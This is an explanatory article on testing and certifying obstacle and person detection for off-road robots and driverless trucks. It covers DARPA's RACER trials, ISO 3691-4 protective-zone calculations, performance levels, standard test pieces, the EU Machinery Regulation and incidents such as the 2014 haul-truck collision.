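A robot that treats every gap in its sensor data as a drop-off will stop constantly. *STEP* (2023) reports this problem from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US Department of Defense competition for robots in tunnels and caves. When a robot turned from a narrow passage into a new room, its lidar had not yet covered the floor, and the software detected drop-offs that did not exist. The team then made the software wait until the robot had scanned an area for long enough and from different positions.

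That check removes false alarms but delays real ones. If it takes one second, a robot at 2 m/s travels 2 metres in the meantime, more than the 1.7 metres it had left. A good trial puts a real drop-off just around a corner so the tester sees both effects. In the test campaign in *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021), robots that used only their current depth readings could also miss obstacles in their sensors' blind spots, and they had trouble with obstacles no larger than the sensors' measurement noise.

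### Grass, water, mud and dust

Tall grass can hide people and rocks from a camera. Suppose that grass 80 cm tall blocks half of the remaining lines of sight every half metre, and that a person 30 cm thick is lying in it 10 metres from a tractor. Lines of sight from a camera 2.5 metres up pass through about 2.3 metres of grass before they reach the person, and only 4 per cent get through. With the camera assumed earlier, about 700 of the 17,000 pixels that the person would cover on bare ground would still show the person, scattered in specks with no outline. With a robot's camera 1 metre up, only about one pixel would.

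Lidar has the same problem because its pulses hit the same stalks. A higher camera helps, and a drone looking straight down would have half of its lines of sight clear. The result also changes with the season, so a test in short spring grass gives little information about the same field in June. Testers should lay a dummy in the crop at several stages of growth, because an upright dummy on mown grass is much easier to detect.

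A still puddle mirrors the sky in a camera image, and its surface can reflect lidar pulses away, leaving a gap that resembles a drop-off. Neither sensor shows how deep the water is, a problem Waymo's cars also had with flooded roads. A dry crust on mud can hide soft ground. A vehicle can detect wheel slip by comparing its wheel speed with its actual speed, but by then it is already in the mud. For such ground, an assessor can ask for a rule based on the map and recent rainfall, and for evidence that the vehicle can back out. To test obstacle detection in dust, a tester can have a second machine drive ahead of the vehicle and place a dummy inside the dust cloud.

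### Off-road datasets

Off-road developers have far less public data than road developers, and much of it comes from a single vehicle. *STONE Dataset* (2026) was designed to provide the all-round view and difficult conditions that its researchers found lacking in earlier collections. It combines lidar, cameras and radar around the whole vehicle. Software labelled the ground automatically, using three geometric features of the lidar data and the path the vehicle had driven.

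Labels taken from a vehicle's driven path or from lidar make large datasets affordable, but both have limits in safety tests. A driven path shows that the vehicle could cross the ground it drove on, but not whether it could cross a rock one metre to the side. Labels based on lidar can share lidar's mistakes. If tall grass hides a ditch from the lidar, the label may be wrong, and a detector that uses lidar and makes the same error will be scored as correct. Before using such data for a final safety test, a developer should have people walk the ground and record what is there.

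*FORWARD* (2025) presents data from a forwarder, a machine that carries logs out of the forest. It is, to its researchers' knowledge, the first public dataset for heavy off-road vehicles with a joint in the middle. The paper notes that traversability depends heavily on a vehicle's size, structure and driveline. A detector trained on a small buggy's data may therefore give wrong results for a forwarder, even in the same forest. Newer datasets include *MS-DOTT* (2026), which combines data from several kinds of sensor.

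### Field trials and DARPA's RACER programme

Some off-road trials do not test perception. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes a full-size off-road vehicle that drove itself over rough terrain at 5 m/s with a safety driver on board. The vehicle used only satellite and inertial positioning, with a reported accuracy of a few centimetres, and the researchers had given it the terrain and obstacles in advance. The trial is therefore evidence about steering and stability, but not about camera-based navigation or obstacle detection.

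*AlphaTruck* (2026) comes closer to testing perception. Its one-fifth-scale vehicle carries all its sensors and computers and drives off road at 6 to 10 m/s. Above about 10 m/s, the sensor data smear, which makes the position estimate worse, and the sensors' range leaves too little time to react.

DARPA tested full-size vehicles in a programme called RACER, which began in 2021. Its two-tonne vehicles carried several lidars, pairs of cameras, infrared cameras and radar, according to Army Technology's *DARPA's uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test*. The announcements give these figures for two of the eight experiments:

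| | Experiment 3, March 2023 | Experiment 4, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Irwin, California | Military training areas in Texas |
| Driverless runs | More than 55 | More than 30 |
| Distance | 246 miles | More than 150 miles |
| Top speed | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| Obstacles | Rocks, bushes, ditches, trees | Vegetation, rocks, slopes, hidden ditches, creeks |

DARPA (2023) reports 24.6 hours for the 246 miles, an average of 10 mph. With the off-road braking figures used earlier, a vehicle needs less than 6 metres to stop from that speed, but about 37 metres from 30 mph. Ditches are hard to see from that distance, so the top speeds were probably possible only on open ground.

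The Texas experiment was a fairer test than most, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). The teams had never worked in the area or seen sensor data from it, and they had no practice before the official courses began. They also drove at night, and DARPA calls the results equivalent. A 12-tonne tracked vehicle also covered more than 30 miles, but it followed a set route.

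DARPA's stated aim for this phase was a higher average speed with fewer human interventions. Its announcement says the teams completed more than 30 runs, but omits the target, the number of interventions, the number of runs started and the reasons for any failures. Even if 30 runs had all succeeded without help, the failure rate under the same conditions could still be almost one in ten, by the calculation used for track trials.

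The programme has since ended. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes army trials in October and November 2025, in which one vehicle helped to clear a lane through a minefield and others scouted ahead during an exercise. DARPA considers the software ready for military programmes and commercial use. It names the perception software as the main achievement and says the team can retrain it for new terrain in about a day. The retrained software needs new tests, but a unit in the field may not have the time or a safe place to run them.

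### A certified sensor and a stop

In warehouses and factories, engineers avoid most of these difficulties by changing the surroundings. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023), the standard for driverless trucks, defines the floor as a "level, smooth, prepared surface". It does not cover public areas, public roads, military use or severe conditions such as extreme climates. Within these limits, a safety-rated sensor monitors a zone ahead of the truck, and the truck stops or slows when anything enters it, without needing to interpret the scene.

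The length of that zone follows from the stopping distance plus allowances for error. Take a truck at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s². The reflector allowance comes from SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for a laser scanner, and the other values are assumptions:

| Part of the zone | Length |
|---|---|
| Distance covered in 0.3 seconds, before the brakes act | 0.45 m |
| Braking distance | 1.13 m |
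| Scanner's ordinary measurement error | 0.10 m |
| Extra error if a reflector is near the zone | 0.35 m |
| Foot in front of the leg that the scanner detects | 0.15 m |
| Worn brakes | 0.11 m |
| **Total** | **2.29 m** |

The allowances add 71 cm. *Using laser scanners* (2015), a study by the German accident insurers' organisation DGUV, found that users of scanners on transport vehicles often ignored these allowances or poorly understood how the scanners work. If the truck in the example had a zone of only 1.58 metres and both scanner errors occurred, it would hit a standing person at almost 1 m/s. An assessor should therefore measure the zone on the finished truck, because a certificate for the scanner does not cover the settings.

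The calculation also counts only the vehicle's speed because, according to SICK's manual, it assumes that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". If the person instead walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s during the 1.8 seconds it takes to stop, they cover 2.9 metres, and the zone would have to be over 5 metres long. Calculations for fixed machines must assume that the person is walking towards the machine. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s to calculate how far a robot arm's detection zone must extend.

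According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), the standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. In the example, the truck is moving at about 1.1 m/s when it hits someone who steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead. The warehouse operator has to deal with this risk separately, for instance by limiting trucks to 1.1 m/s wherever a person could appear at that distance.

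### Performance levels

Because the truck depends on its sensor and brakes, the standard limits how often they may fail. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, has five performance levels from a to e. Each corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
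| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Engineers choose the required performance level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. For driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4 requires level d for detecting people and controlling the brakes, according to TÜV Rheinland.

The dangerous failure rates of all parts in the chain add up. DirectIndustry's *Mobile danger zone guarding*, a product listing, gives a level d scanner a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the safety controller has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the brake control 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each run 4,800 hours a year would then have about two dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the way before someone noticed the fault.

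This figure covers only faults, not cases where a working scanner fails to detect something, such as a leg in black trousers. The standards for scanners separately require the sensor to detect objects of a given size and darkness. The scanner in the listing can detect a surface that reflects only 1.8 per cent of the light.

### Test objects in the standards

| Document | What it covers | How it treats obstacle detection |
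|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Driverless trucks on prepared floors | The truck must stop before it touches a stationary person; the usual test pieces are a lying cylinder 20 cm thick and an upright one 7 cm thick |
| IEC 61496-3 (2025) | Safety laser scanners, indoors | The scanner must detect test pieces; the smallest detectable size is between 3 and 20 cm, depending on the scanner |
| ISO 18497 (2018, revised 2024) | Highly automated farm machines | The 2018 edition uses a barrel-shaped object in place of a person |
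| ISO 17757 (2019) | Driverless mining and earth-moving machines | Relies mainly on a risk assessment and on controlled access to the area |
| IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) | Sensors and combinations of sensors that protect people | Covers telling people apart from other objects; sorts sensors into performance classes |

A cylinder is a good substitute for a leg when testing a sensor that only measures distance. A laser scanner does not distinguish people from other objects, so if it detects a dark cylinder 7 cm thick, it will probably detect a leg of the same thickness and darkness. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the current edition of IEC 61496-3, relies on this by defining detection capability as the ability to detect specified test pieces. The standard excludes outdoor use and complex classification of objects.

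The same reasoning fails for a camera with a learned detector. In 2016, Steen and colleagues at Aarhus University trained a neural network to detect the barrel from the draft of ISO 18497. Its precision was 99.9 per cent in row crops and 90.8 per cent in grass, but it did not detect people in the images. A farm machine with that detector could pass the barrel test and drive into a farm worker. Conversely, a detector trained only on people may correctly ignore the plastic barrel and fail the test.

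The committee for the American standard on automated guided vehicles, B56.5, has considered adding a human-shaped test piece to its existing three, according to Bostelman, Hong and Eastman. That would test a learned detector more fairly, but developers could tune the detector to one dummy, as they can for car braking tests. Assessors would still need enough encounters with varied people to measure a miss rate.

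That number is large. Suppose that each truck finds a person in its way once an hour and that its detector misses one in 100,000. This alone causes 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, ten times the upper limit for level d. Staying within the limit would take a miss rate of one in a million. Demonstrating that takes 3 million encounters without a miss, or about 190 working days for a fleet of 1,000 trucks that run 16 hours a day. (ISO 13849-1 does not count such misses as failures, so this comparison is only a guide to scale.)

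IEC TS 62998-1 allows more use of cameras. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery*, it covers distinguishing people from other objects, and sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. This would suit a pavement delivery robot, which operates around untrained bystanders. But the document is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard, and it leaves the manufacturer to do much of the work of showing that the sensor performs as claimed.

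### Certified camera systems

Some camera systems have safety certificates. SICK's *safeVisionary2* is a time-of-flight camera, which measures the distance at every pixel by sending out light and timing its return. SICK calls it the first such camera certified to performance level c, but ISO 3691-4 requires the higher level d for detecting people. The camera's safety range is 2 metres, according to Cutting Tool Engineering. With the allowances from the worked example, a truck that relied on it alone could drive at only about 1.3 m/s.

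The camera is more useful alongside a scanner. A laser scanner monitors one flat layer near the floor, so it can detect a table's legs but miss the tabletop, and it can miss a load that hangs over the aisle. *Safe 3D environment perception opens up new dimensions*, a page by the distributor TruServ, recommends the camera for stairs and for obstacles above the scanner's layer. It claims that two cameras can reach level d for detecting stairs, although glare or dust could affect both.

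According to DGUV's guidance on fixed machines, the zone a camera monitors cannot extend down to the floor, because the camera would report the floor as an obstacle. The zone should begin no more than 20 cm above the ground. On a truck, the lying test cylinder, which is 20 cm thick, could fit entirely beneath a zone that starts at that height, and so could the arms and legs of someone who has collapsed. The scanner's lower layer can cover that space if it is set correctly.

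*Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (Vision Systems Design, 2026) describes a newer system that also uses time-of-flight sensing, but to protect people near fixed industrial robots. It slows or stops the robot when "someone or something" comes too close. Like SICK's camera, it relies on distance measurements, so it does not need to recognise a person.

Trucks would be more efficient if they could tell people from objects, because they could pass close to a pallet but keep well away from a worker. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is developing camera-based detection of people for factories, and its *PROTECT* describes a prototype. A developer can gain some of the benefit without certifying the learned detector by using it only to slow the truck earlier or choose a wider path, while the certified scanner controls the emergency stop. A detector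 error then wastes time but does not weaken the emergency stop, as long as the detector cannot shorten the scanner's zone.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, new machines sold in the European Union must meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. Machines already on the market before that date can still be sold. The regulation covers warehouse trucks and many field robots, but it excludes military machinery, road vehicles and farm tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor rules. A purpose-built weeding robot and a driverless tractor may therefore have to meet different rules.

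The regulation has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for a year. People must always be able to correct the machine. The regulation also prohibits changes to settings during a learning phase if they could create a hazard.

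According to a summary by the European Parliament, six categories of product need assessment by an independent body. Two concern safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. One covers separate safety components, and the other covers machines with these functions built in.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the regulation does not define the term. The rules about a learning phase suggest machines that continue to change in use, but the mention of machine learning approaches could cover any trained network. A summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, refers more broadly to AI modules that use "learning techniques" for safety functions. If the term covers only machines that change in use, a truck with a frozen person detector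 might avoid the compulsory outside assessment, although a frozen network can miss people too. A manufacturer who wants to avoid a dispute would do best to assume that the term includes frozen detectors.

The requirements will change again. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that an EU regulation of July 2026 exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

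### Incidents on land

In August 2014, at an iron ore mine in Western Australia, a driver turned a water cart at an intersection into the path of a driverless haul truck. The state's mines regulator concluded that the truck's speed and response did not allow it to avoid the collision. It also criticised how the mine managed changes to the roads in the control system. A truck at 40 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² (an assumed value) needs about 36 metres to stop, so no sensor could have prevented a collision with a vehicle that turned in front of it at half that distance. Avoiding the collision depended on the system that should have shared each vehicle's intended path with the other.

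Delivery robots are also obstacles for cars. On 27 December 2024 a Waymo car in Los Angeles turned right and hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot that was trying to get from the road onto the pavement. Waymo stated that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard, and that the car hit it at about 4 mph (6 km/h). The label was accurate, but a delivery robot, unlike a dustbin, moves by itself. Waymo did not say whether the label affected its prediction of the robot's path. A tester can check this by having such a robot reverse and turn at the kerb while a car approaches.

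In July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire in a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado in Erith, near London. The robots carry goods on top of a storage grid that workers normally stay off, so a sensor certified for detecting people would have been the wrong safeguard. Ocado said the collision caused the fire but did not explain why the robots collided, which an assessor of a similar system would need to know.

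Public evidence is scarcest for military vehicles. Both ISO 3691-4 and the EU regulation exclude them, and DARPA's announcements include distances and speeds but not interventions or causes of failure. Armies may have good reasons to keep a vehicle's weaknesses secret from an enemy, but an independent assessor with access to the records could still check the number of interventions per mile, the causes of stopped runs, and how often the vehicles failed to detect a person lying in cover. Military vehicles have to detect such people more often than pavement robots do, and tall grass leaves very little of a person visible to their cameras.
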